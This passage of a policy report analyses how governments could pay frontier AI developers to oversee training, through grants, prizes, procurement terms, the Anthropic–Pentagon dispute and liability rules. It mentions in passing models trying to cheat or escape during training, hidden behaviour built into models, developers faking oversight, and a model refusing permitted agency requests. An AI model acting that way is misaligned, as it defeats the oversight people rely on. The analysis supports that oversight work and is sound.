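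Paying for computing on the developer's own systems would also ease the problem of secrecy. NAIRR's first call required all results to be publishable, and referred anyone expecting commercial secrets to the individual computing providers. The British call was even less suitable for a frontier developer because applicants reviewed one another's proposals, so a competitor might have read a company's plan for supervising its next model. If the run stays on the company's own machines, the evaluator is the only outsider who needs access, on terms like those Anthropic and OpenAI have already granted to METR and others.

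#### Who sets the terms

Developers that help design a subsidy could shape it to suit themselves, which political scientists call capture. Anthropic and OpenAI already fund the Alignment Project. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's money did not influence the selection process, and the company gave it when AISI already had a pool of reviewed proposals. But the application guidance allowed each funder to score proposals by its own criteria, and Anthropic had been a member since the project's launch.

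There is no sign that any company misused this, and the possible damage is small while the grants go to outside researchers. The worst plausible result is a bias towards questions that interest the companies. A grant for use, however, would go to the same companies. Officials would have to consult them because they know most about what oversight costs and what standard would be reasonable, and each company would have a reason to recommend a standard that it already meets.

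OpenAI similarly argues that companies like itself are best placed to do the work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, while outsiders explore ideas that may not fit any company's plans. This is a sensible description of who can do what, but under this division of labour the public pays for the exploratory research and developers alone decide how much oversight their own models get.

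### Paying only for results

A government could avoid much of the haggling over plans by paying only when somebody succeeds. A prize rewards whoever first solves a stated problem. Under an advance purchase commitment, the government promises to buy a product at a set price if anyone makes it.

Prizes can attract effort worth far more than the prize money. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, studied a century of competitions run by the Royal Agricultural Society of England from 1839. Larger prize programmes drew many more entries and seem to have improved patent quality. Medals mattered more than cash. A respected prize for catching planted faults might therefore be good value.

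A method that wins a prize may still go unused. In 2009 Netflix paid $1m for a set of algorithms that predicted viewers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own. Amatriain and Basilico (2012), two Netflix engineers, explained in *Netflix Recommendations: Beyond the 5 stars* that the company never used the full winning entry because the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering work, though it did adopt two algorithms from an earlier stage of the contest. An oversight method that wins a prize but costs $50m to run would also go unused.

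An advance commitment can pay for use as well as invention. In the best-known example, governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5bn to buy pneumococcal vaccine for poor countries. Manufacturers received $7 a dose for roughly the first fifth of their supply, in return for selling the rest at no more than $3.50. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, report that three vaccines resulted and more than 150m children received them. They could not observe what would have happened without the promise, and the first vaccines were already close to completion when the donors made it. The scheme is therefore better evidence that a commitment can get a nearly finished product into wide use than that it can prompt an invention.

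Oversight is not widely used. A government could promise $30m for each of the next ten frontier training runs in which an independent evaluator finds that the overseers catch at least 80% of realistic planted faults. If no developer passed, taxpayers would pay only the evaluator's fees. If developers thought they had a 75% chance of passing, the promise would have to rise to $40m to be worth as much to them as a guaranteed $30m, because they would bear the cost of failure.

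A large developer can carry that risk, but a university team usually can't, so grants remain the better way to pay for early research. The commitment would also waste money if existing monitors already met the pass mark. Setting the mark above the best current score would prevent this, unless developers had hidden how well their monitors perform.

Developers would also have to believe that the money will still be there when they finish. The vaccine donors signed binding agreements, and the World Bank took responsibility for the payments. An announcement alone would be less convincing, particularly from a government whose second round of alignment grants did not open as announced.

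## What government contracts ask about training

A government can also reward oversight as a customer, through the profit on its contracts (K in the inequality). The US federal government already attaches conditions to the language models it buys. The main ones come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets spending policy for federal agencies, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of their shared purchasing. Both sets of conditions refer to training, but neither requires anyone to supervise it.

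### The OMB memo

In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully and stay ideologically neutral. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo better known as M-26-04, OMB director Russell Vought told agencies how to carry out the order.

An agency that invites offers for a language model must ask each vendor for:

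- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which usually summarises the training process, the known risks and the test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles.

Frontier developers already publish documents like the first three items, and a general inbox is enough for the last, so they can meet the minimum without changing how they train.

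The agency may also ask about pre-training, when a model learns from a huge body of text, and post-training, which shapes how it behaves. The suggested questions cover steps that affect factual accuracy, content filters, red teaming for bias (trying to provoke biased outputs), and any training done abroad. Vought wants these extra requests to focus on actions directly relevant to the two principles. An agency could perhaps present a question about deception during training as one about truthfulness, but it would struggle to justify a question about sabotage.

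Another optional question is whether the developer changed the model to comply with regulation from any government other than the US federal government. As worded, this covers California as well as the European Union. A developer that improved its monitoring to satisfy a safety law in either place might have to report the change to a buyer whose main concern is political bias. The memo sets no penalty for reporting such a change, but a cautious vendor might still prefer to have none to report.

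Agency staff check the answers by reading them. The memo does not set up any inspectors, and it advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where possible. Many agencies also buy through resellers, who know only what the developer chooses to tell them.

The answers mostly work as a pass-or-fail test. A footnote allows agencies to use them more broadly when comparing offers, provided the invitation lists the relevant factors. An agency could then give extra marks for well-supervised training, but it is not required to.

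The memo exempts national security systems, including those used for intelligence work and military command, though Vought encourages agencies to apply it there where practicable. It will expire on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it, so a developer cannot count on being rewarded under it for spending on oversight of a model it will sell in 2028.

### The GSA clause

GSA's clause 552.239-7001 becomes part of the contract. GSA published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March and asked for comments on a revised draft in June, in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The current version took effect on 19 October as a "deviation". Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes a deviation as policy that lasts until GSA withdraws it or makes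 a formal rule.

| | March draft | June draft | In force since October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | AI systems of all kinds | Language models that process government data, except in common commercial products | Language models that process government data, including document and productivity tools |
| Duty that reaches training | Make commercial efforts to develop the system in line with the two principles | Ensure that the model is developed in line with them | Make reasonable efforts to design, train and configure the model for accuracy |
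| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for the cost of removing the system | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped, and only after written notice and a failure to fix the problem | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The June column draws on Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) and Will's report. That draft's duty to "ensure" a result alarmed vendors, and the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts. The final wording is close to what the group requested.

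The strongest training requirement in either text is the contractor's duty to make reasonable efforts to produce a model that answers factual questions accurately and acknowledges uncertainty. A developer could meet it by training the model on well-sourced answers, without anyone watching for the model's attempts to cheat or escape. The word "reasonable" is also open to dispute, because nobody has settled how much a reasonable developer spends on supervision.

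#### Notice, tests and trials

The contractor has seven days to tell the government about a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails, makes it less truthful or increases bias. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any harm found (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). Zava points out that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the government may get no advance warning. The rule also favours developers that do not look hard for problems.

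The government can run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses. It tests the system its staff use, so a vendor cannot submit a specially prepared version. The June draft allowed tests without warning (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The March draft further protected against gaming by classing the government's test questions as government data, which vendors could not use for training.

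These tests can show that a model behaves badly when tested, but not whether the developer's overseers would have noticed the same behaviour during training, or how the developer responded to its own alarms.

The clause also requires the contractor, before withdrawing a model, to make reasonable efforts to give the government access to its successor for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. It currently provides only for access and documentation, though this would be a convenient time to ask how the developer supervised the successor's training.

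#### When the buyer wants fewer safeguards

The March draft would have barred an AI system from refusing a government request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". Many developers forbid certain uses of their models, and this rule would have overridden those limits for any lawful government purpose. The same issue was central to Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department. GSA added that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, but a vendor that enforced its limits with a separate filter would have had to switch the filter off.

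GSA dropped the sentence in June, the law firm Wiley reported in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). The June draft also limited the government's licence to the contract's purposes and to features the vendor already sold commercially. The episode shows that K can reward removing a safeguard as easily as adding one.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that the final wording is much better but still leaves some room for an official to coerce a vendor. Vague terms make this easier. For example, the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she could not interpret exactly.

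### What happens after a breach

The contractor must normally report its own breaches first. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, also from Wiley, describes a duty to tell the contracting officer about a material violation within 72 hours. To help show that it is complying, the contractor uses statements from subcontractors and records of its own checks on them, which are evidence of process rather than results.

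The government can then suspend use of the model. If it pays by usage, the vendor immediately loses revenue. The government can also end the contract for cause and charge the vendor for removing the system, up to the 25% cap. On a hypothetical $20m order, that charge is at most $5m, a tenth of the $50m cost of oversight.

Vought's memo tells agencies to state in the contract that the relevant requirements are "material" to eligibility and payment, so that an agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. But an agency that has built its work around a model would also suffer from losing it, so vendors may doubt that the agency would end the contract.

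#### Liability for false statements

Materiality also matters under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. An employee who reports the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Such suits could work well for training, because the employees who run the monitors know whether the monitors were switched on.

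In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that courts deciding whether a requirement is material should consider how the government behaves in practice, as well as whether it calls the requirement material. If an agency knows that vendors are ignoring a condition and pays them anyway, it will find it harder to argue later that the condition was material.

In the earlier faking example, a developer could spend $2m to fake oversight and collect $30m. If a court put the government's loss at $30m, the developer would owe $90m, and a 31% chance of being caught would be enough to make faking unprofitable. But the government would have received a working model, so a court might put the loss much lower. At $5m, the developer would owe $15m and, if it kept the contract profit, would come out $13m ahead even if the government always caught it. (This leaves out the penalties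 for each claim and the loss of future contracts.)

Exact promises are easier to enforce than vague ones. A prosecutor would have trouble proving that a developer failed to make reasonable efforts, but could use logs to prove that it monitored fewer than the promised 95% of training episodes.

### The precedent in defence cybersecurity

The US Defense Department has spent years trying to make suppliers prove their data security, which is similarly hard to see from outside. Since the end of 2017, contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information have had to meet 110 security requirements. At first, the department largely relied on their assurances that they did. From late 2020, it also asked them to assess themselves and submit a score, which can range from −203 to 110.

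Some of those scores were badly wrong. The defence contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, its consultant told it the true score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. In 2025 it paid $4.6m to settle a False Claims Act case that a whistleblower had started.

The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC. In its first phase, most contractors would continue to assess themselves, but doing so would become a formal condition of winning contracts. In the second, due on 10 November 2026, many would need a certificate from an independent assessor. In July the department suspended the second phase and began a 60-day review (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*), but it kept the self-assessments.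 Singsit (2026), in *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors*, attributes the suspension to concern about the burden on small contractors.

Cost was part of that burden. In its 2024 rule, the department estimated that independent certification would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years, compared with $37,000 for a self-assessment. These figures exclude the security measures themselves, which contractors were already supposed to have in place.

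There were also too few assessors. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, counted about 100, while experts said the programme needed thousands. The department had expected about 77,000 companies to need a certificate every three years, so each assessor would have had to complete roughly 255 assessments a year.

Evidence on compliance is poor, partly because it comes mostly from surveys by companies that sell security services. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that self-assessment scores had reached a record high by August 2026, but that contractors themselves doubted their accuracy. *Contractors’ CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) covers two surveys which found that contractors had grown more confident about compliance while their ability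 to prove it lagged. The scores may partly reflect real improvement, but nobody can tell how much without independent checks.

Expecting to need certificates does seem to have changed companies' behaviour. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey in which most respondents were still working towards certification or already had it, and security spending had hardly changed. The survey came from Redspin, which sells these assessments, so its respondents were probably keener on certification than most.

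An oversight condition for AI would avoid some of these problems, because there are only a few frontier developers and a $105,000 fee is about 0.2% of the $50m that oversight costs in the running example. The shortage of assessors could still recur on a smaller scale, since few people outside the companies know how to test the supervision of a frontier training run.

The suspension is a more serious warning, because a supplier that paid for certification early had less of an advantage than it expected once the government let uncertified rivals keep bidding. DARS's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) also ordered officials to remove some security requirements from existing contracts. If the developer in the running example thought there was a 40% chance that the government would drop an oversight condition before the award, it would need the prospect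 of $50m in contract profit, up from $30m, before it bought the oversight.

### A condition that would require oversight

European contract terms come a little closer to covering how developers train AI. In 2025, a European Commission network of public buyers updated its model contract clauses for AI. Under the clauses for high-risk systems, suppliers promise to manage the quality of their training data, document the system and accept audits. The clauses are voluntary, though, and the human oversight they cover happens while the system is in use.

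A contract that required oversight of training could contain these terms (the figures are hypothetical):

1. The contractor supplies only models whose developer monitored at least 95% of the reinforcement learning episodes in which the model used tools. This applies to every training run that contributed to the model.
2. An evaluator that the agency chose and paid planted realistic faults in those runs. The developer's overseers caught at least 80% of the faults and wrongly flagged no more than 1% of the clean episodes.
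3. The developer logged every serious alarm and its response, and gave the evaluator access to the logs.
4. A senior officer of the developer signs a statement that the developer met these terms. The agency treats the statement as material to the award and to payment.
5. The same terms apply to any successor model, and the agency receives the evaluator's results before its 30-day trial begins.
6. The agency holds back 10% of each payment, and keeps the money if the developer did not meet the terms.

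No existing model could qualify, because an evaluator cannot plant faults in a training run that has finished. The agency would have to announce the condition well in advance and apply it only to models whose training began after a certain date. The fifth term would help with existing contracts, since an agency could keep using its current model and apply the condition when the vendor replaced it.

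The first term covers every training run that contributes to the model because a developer might otherwise train its main model without the extra oversight, adjust a copy for the government and supervise only the adjustment. The fourth requires the developer's own signature because the contractor is often a reseller that knows little about the training. The False Claims Act also applies to a company that causes another to submit a false claim, so a developer could not escape liability by selling through a reseller.

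The sixth term gives the agency a remedy it might actually use. A vendor can correct a faulty filter within a few weeks of receiving a notice, but a developer that failed to supervise a model's training would have to train it again. Keeping 10% of the payment, or $30m on a $300m contract, penalizes the developer without taking the model away from the agency's staff.

#### Would a developer accept it?

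Suppose two equally matched developers bid for a contract worth $100m in profit, and each has the $30m gap from the running example. If both comply, each has an even chance of winning, worth $50m, so each is $20m better off than if it had stayed out. If one expects the other to refuse, it should still comply, because it would then win for certain and gain $70m. If it also refused, the most it could expect is $50m, from an even chance of winning if the agency dropped the condition.

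This works only if the contract yields more than $60m in profit. Below that, half the profit is less than the $30m gap, so a developer that expects its rival to comply does better not to bid. With three equal bidders, the threshold rises to $90m. More competition therefore makes the condition more expensive to impose, unless several agencies adopt it so that one supervised model can win many contracts.

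Extra marks for oversight would be less strict than a pass-or-fail rule, and would still leave the agency with a supplier if every bidder refused the oversight. But on the $100m contract, those marks would have to raise a developer's chance of winning by 30 percentage points to close the gap. Few agencies would give that much weight to a safety measure that mainly benefits people outside the agency.

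The condition covers only models that the government buys, so a developer could supervise the model it meant to sell and neglect an experimental one. An agency could extend the condition to all of a developer's large training runs, but a second run could double the cost of oversight without raising the profit on the contract.

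## Bargaining power in the US federal contracts of 2025

How much an agency can demand of a developer depends on what each would do without a deal. The US government signed contracts with four frontier developers in 2025 and had a dispute with one of them, Anthropic, in 2026, which provides some evidence of how strong the government's bargaining position is.

### How a buyer and a seller divide the gain

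The bargaining model that Tsoy uses for access fees, which comes from the mathematician John Nash, also fits a government contract. Each side gets at least its outside option, and the two then divide whatever extra the deal creates:

developer's profit = D + φ × (G − D − A)

G is the total gain from the deal. D is the profit the developer could make by serving other customers with the same staff and computing power, and A is what the agency would gain from its next-best supplier. φ is again the seller's bargaining power, which is one half if the two sides are evenly matched. There is no deal if D + A exceeds G.

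Suppose a model is worth $300m to an agency and costs the developer $160m to supply, so G is $140m. The next-best supplier would leave the agency $60m better off, and the developer has no other use for its capacity. The developer gets half of the remaining $80m, so the price is $200m and the developer makes a $40m profit.

In the running example, the agency now asks for the oversight. This costs the developer $30m, net of the saving in damages, and lowers G to $110m. Who ultimately bears this cost depends on each side's alternatives to the contract.

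| Alternatives | Price without oversight | Price with oversight | Developer's profit without and with oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $200m | $215m | $40m, then $25m |
| The agency has no other supplier | $230m | $245m | $70m, then $55m |
| A strong rival offers the agency a gain of $120m and need not do the oversight | $170m | No deal | $10m, then nothing |
| The same rival must do the oversight too | $170m | $200m | $10m, then $10m |
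| The developer could earn $60m from other customers | $230m | No deal | $70m, then $60m from the others |

In the original case, the price rises by $15m, so the developer and the agency each pay half of the $30m cost of meeting the condition. If a strong rival is exempt from the condition, the rival takes the contract. If the rival also has to meet the condition, its best offer gets worse by $30m, so the developer can raise its price by the full $30m and the agency pays the whole cost.

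The agency would therefore spend $15m to $30m on oversight that mostly benefits other people, by sparing them an expected $60m of harm that the developer could not pay for. An agency that considers only its own budget would not ask for this oversight. To do so, the agency would need either an order from a higher authority or its own reason to want it.

### What the 2025 contracts were worth

The Defense Department's AI office awarded contracts to OpenAI in June 2025 and to Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. According to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*, each contract had a ceiling of $200m, and the total would reach $800m only if the office exercised every option. The office wanted the companies to develop "agentic" systems, which carry out tasks as well as write text.

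A developer that received the full $200m at a hypothetical 20% margin would make $40m, enough to cover the $30m gap with $10m left over. But the $200m is a ceiling, and the office does not have to spend all of it. If it spent less than $150m, the profit would not cover the gap.

The $40m also counts towards K only if the developer would lose it by refusing the oversight. All four companies got the same ceiling, and there is no sign that any payment depended on how they supervised training. If no payment did, K was zero.

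The awards were small for most of the companies. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $10bn in June 2025, so the full $200m ceiling was worth about a week of sales. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400bn in 2025, or $200m in less than five hours. The money would have mattered more to xAI, by far the smallest business of the four. A fixed ceiling also matters less each year to companies growing this fast. In 2026, Anthropic estimated that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue that year in its dispute with the Pentagon.

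#### Access for a dollar

The civilian deals brought developers almost no revenue. Through its OneGov programme, GSA negotiates terms for the whole federal government, and in 2025 it agreed prices of about a dollar or less per agency with leading AI developers. At a dollar each, a thousand agencies would pay $1,000 in total. The developer still has to run the model for them, so it makes a loss, and K is negative even before any oversight is required.

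An agency also has little leverage over a supplier that charges only $1, because withholding 10% of the payment for a breach would cost the supplier ten cents.

Developers presumably accepted these prices because they expected other benefits, including publicity. OpenAI and xAI both used their Pentagon awards to announce new business units for government customers.

Government work also gives a supplier access that a newcomer cannot get quickly. Anthropic's clearance for top-secret work took 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a ruling in the later dispute. Defence contractors then build the model into their own products, which brings the developer sales beyond its federal contracts.

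These benefits are hard to value. Suppose a developer spends $10m serving agencies for a dollar each, and the oversight condition adds the $30m gap. The developer then needs an expected $40m in later profit to break even. If cheap access has a one-in-four chance of leading to paid work, that work would have to bring in $160m of profit.

The low prices suggest that the government had considerable bargaining power in 2025 and used it to save money. It could have asked for oversight instead. If a developer would have made $30m more profit at the ordinary price than at the discounted one, the government could have closed the gap by giving up the discount.

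### The dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. When Anthropic won its two-year Pentagon contract in July 2025, its usage policy for the department ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. By January 2026, the policy did allow foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic could rely only on the contract, because it could not see how the department used Claude or block a request.

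In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law.

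The department objected to giving a supplier any say over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had wanted officials to call the company for permission in real time if they needed an exception. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

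Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said many of the department's other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

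Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had already offered to help the department move to another supplier. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal notice reached the company on 4 March. The same morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and told him they were "very close".

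OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to staff. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that by June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements.

Outsiders had trouble finding out what the suppliers had agreed to. The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's dealings with all four companies (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

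#### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, and the company challenged them in different courts.

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A statute on military supply chains (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
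| Other measures in the case | Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | None |
| Winner | Anthropic, on most claims | The Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Did the government retaliate against Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Michael had justified the designation largely by arguing that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model after delivering it, and the department then argued that the company might tamper with a future version.

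Lin did not accept that this was the real reason. Officials had raised no such concern in the years they had worked with Anthropic, and Hegseth threatened the designation only after the dispute became public. The department and its cloud providers also tested every new model before using it.

The D.C. Circuit took Hegseth's worries more seriously in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). ("Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department.) Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, thought it was reasonable to fear that an overly constrained model could shut down and make a military operation fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

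At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Courthouse News reported that Anthropic's lawyer answered the problem of hidden limits by saying Hegseth could decline to buy new versions of Claude if he did not trust his department's tests of them.

The two courts disagree about the government's motives, but both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain but cannot stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work, and other agencies cannot enforce Trump's ban. Lin also said that the Pentagon had always been free to choose another supplier by ordinary means.

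Neither case is over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its challenge, arguing that the majority gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The government's appeal against an earlier, temporary order from Lin was also still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

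*Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that a defence bill pending in Congress would bar officials from designating a domestic company as a supply chain risk for declining contract terms.

### Could an agency demand oversight?

The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about how the military could use Claude, not about training-time oversight. But an agency that wanted oversight would have to rely on the same sources of bargaining power.

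Nearly all of that power came from the threat to Anthropic's other sales rather than from the $200m contract. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures could cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and could reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". At a 20% margin, even $2bn of lost sales would cost it $400m in profit, compared with at most $40m from the contract. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company, worried about the designation, and one partner had replaced Claude with a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

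Anthropic still refused, because it regarded the two limits as essential to its purpose. A developer that objects to oversight only because of its cost should be easier to persuade. In the running example, it would accept oversight if it faced any credible threat of losing more than $30m in profit.

But a lawful threat would have to be much narrower than Hegseth's. Lin struck down the order to contractors, which put far more of Anthropic's revenue at risk than losing the contract did. An agency that keeps to ordinary purchasing can threaten only to withdraw its own business, along with any reputation and later sales that come with it.

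#### Few suppliers and easy switching

Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service on the day of Trump's order, and Treasury staff lost access within a week. But in September, more than six months after the order, the Pentagon was still preparing to finish moving classified work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). An agency that wants to make demands later should therefore avoid building its systems around one model.

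The ability to switch suppliers helps an agency demand oversight only if another supplier will agree to that oversight. Hegseth could risk losing Anthropic because he expected its rivals to accept his terms. If an agency asked for costly oversight, three of the four developers might refuse. The fourth would then be its only supplier and, in the bargaining example, could charge $245m instead of $215m.

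A supplier also has much more bargaining power when nobody else can offer what it sells. In April, a few weeks after the designation, senior White House officials were talking with Amodei about possible uses of Anthropic's new Mythos model. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. An oversight condition would be hardest to impose on the developer with the most capable model, which may also be the developer whose training most needs supervision.

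#### What the buyer wants

The Pentagon used its bargaining power to remove limits on what it could do. It did not ask for protection for outsiders against an accident during training, and in the bargaining model it had no financial reason to. The OMB memo and GSA clause have the same weakness, since their questions about training are mainly meant to show whether a model will be accurate and politically neutral.

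But the Pentagon has a reason to care about training. It argued in court that a supplier could build hidden behaviour into a new version of a model and that the Pentagon's own tests would miss it. An independent evaluator who watched the training could look for such behaviour. The government conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model, so the same check would make sense for every supplier.

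If the Pentagon valued that reassurance at $30m, the oversight would pay for itself within the contract. In the bargaining example, G would return to $140m and the price would rise to $230m. The developer would make $40m after paying for the oversight, and both it and the department would be as well off as before.

However, the department and the public might want the evaluator to look for different things. Katsas worried about a model that refuses to act. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. A military evaluator might spend most of its time looking for unwanted refusals and very little looking for deception or attempts to escape. A developer that had trained its model to be cautious could also worry that officials would treat its records as evidence of a supply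 chain risk.

#### Whether the terms will last

Anthropic's two limits had applied throughout its work for the department, including when the department signed the contract in July 2025. Within months the department demanded their removal, and the following February it threatened the company. A developer deciding whether to spend $50m on oversight has to consider that the officials who asked for it may soon change their demands.

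Suppose the developer expects $40m in profit from the contract. This covers the $30m gap only if the chance of losing the contract before any profit arrives is below 25%. Working for the government may also make the developer more exposed to political disputes. If a dispute would cost it $400m, a 2.5% chance of one would cancel the $10m it would otherwise gain.

A cancellation payment would remove some of this risk. The agency could promise to pay up to $30m of the developer's oversight costs if it ended the contract for any reason other than a breach. That promise would bind the government even if its policy or the defence secretary changed. It would not cover sales lost through a supply chain designation, so developers would still have to rely on the courts or the bill in Congress for protection against a designation.

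## Liability rules that reward documented oversight

A government contract rewards oversight only if the developer wants the government's business. Liability is harder to avoid, because anyone the developer's model injures may be able to sue, including people hurt by an accident during training. A developer that expects to pay for such harm can save money by preventing accidents and, under some rules, by proving that it was careful. Both savings count towards L in the inequality.

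### Negligence and strict liability

In most American accident cases, the victim must prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee says that, under the state's general rule, people are responsible for injuries caused by a "want of ordinary care or skill". Under a common economic test, from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. In the running example, $50m of oversight prevents $80m of expected harm, so a developer that skipped it would be negligent.

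Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. American courts apply this rule to a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that developing frontier AI belongs in the same group.

Under a negligence rule, a developer that can document its oversight may owe nothing, even after a disaster. Under strict liability, the same records are no defence, and oversight reduces what the developer owes only by preventing accidents.

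So far, the running example has assumed strict liability, under which the court takes the developer's $5bn after every accident. Oversight lowers expected damages from $50m to $30m, so L is $20m. Under negligence, if the court never made a mistake, oversight would lower expected damages from $50m to zero, so L would be $50m, just enough to pay for the oversight.

Negligence has this advantage only because the developer can't pay the full damages. A developer that could pay $20bn would save $80m under strict liability and would buy the oversight under either rule.

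Strict liability is better at discouraging models that are too dangerous to train at all. Even with the oversight, the training run imposes $120m of expected harm on other people. A careful developer would pay none of that under negligence, but $30m under strict liability. Weil's summary of his proposal, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, points out that current law does not count declining to build the system as a reasonable precaution.

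Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because negligence takes more account of a risky activity's benefits to others. Under strict liability, as under a tax on risk, a developer might cancel a training run that would do more good than harm.

### When courts cannot judge the training

Real courts make mistakes, especially about something as technical as the supervision of a training run. Let u be the chance that a court holds a careless developer liable after an accident, and w the chance that it holds a careful one liable. In the running example,

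L = $50m × u − $30m × w

| Rule | u | w | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 100% | 100% | $20m |
| Negligence, court always right | 100% | 0% | $50m |
| Negligence, court often wrong | 50% | 10% | $22m |
| Negligence, court guessing | 50% | 50% | $10m |

If courts cannot judge training methods at all, strict liability gives developers a better incentive than negligence, because they save money on every accident they prevent, whether or not anyone understands how. But if courts never blamed a careful developer, they would need to catch a careless one only 40% of the time for negligence to work as well.

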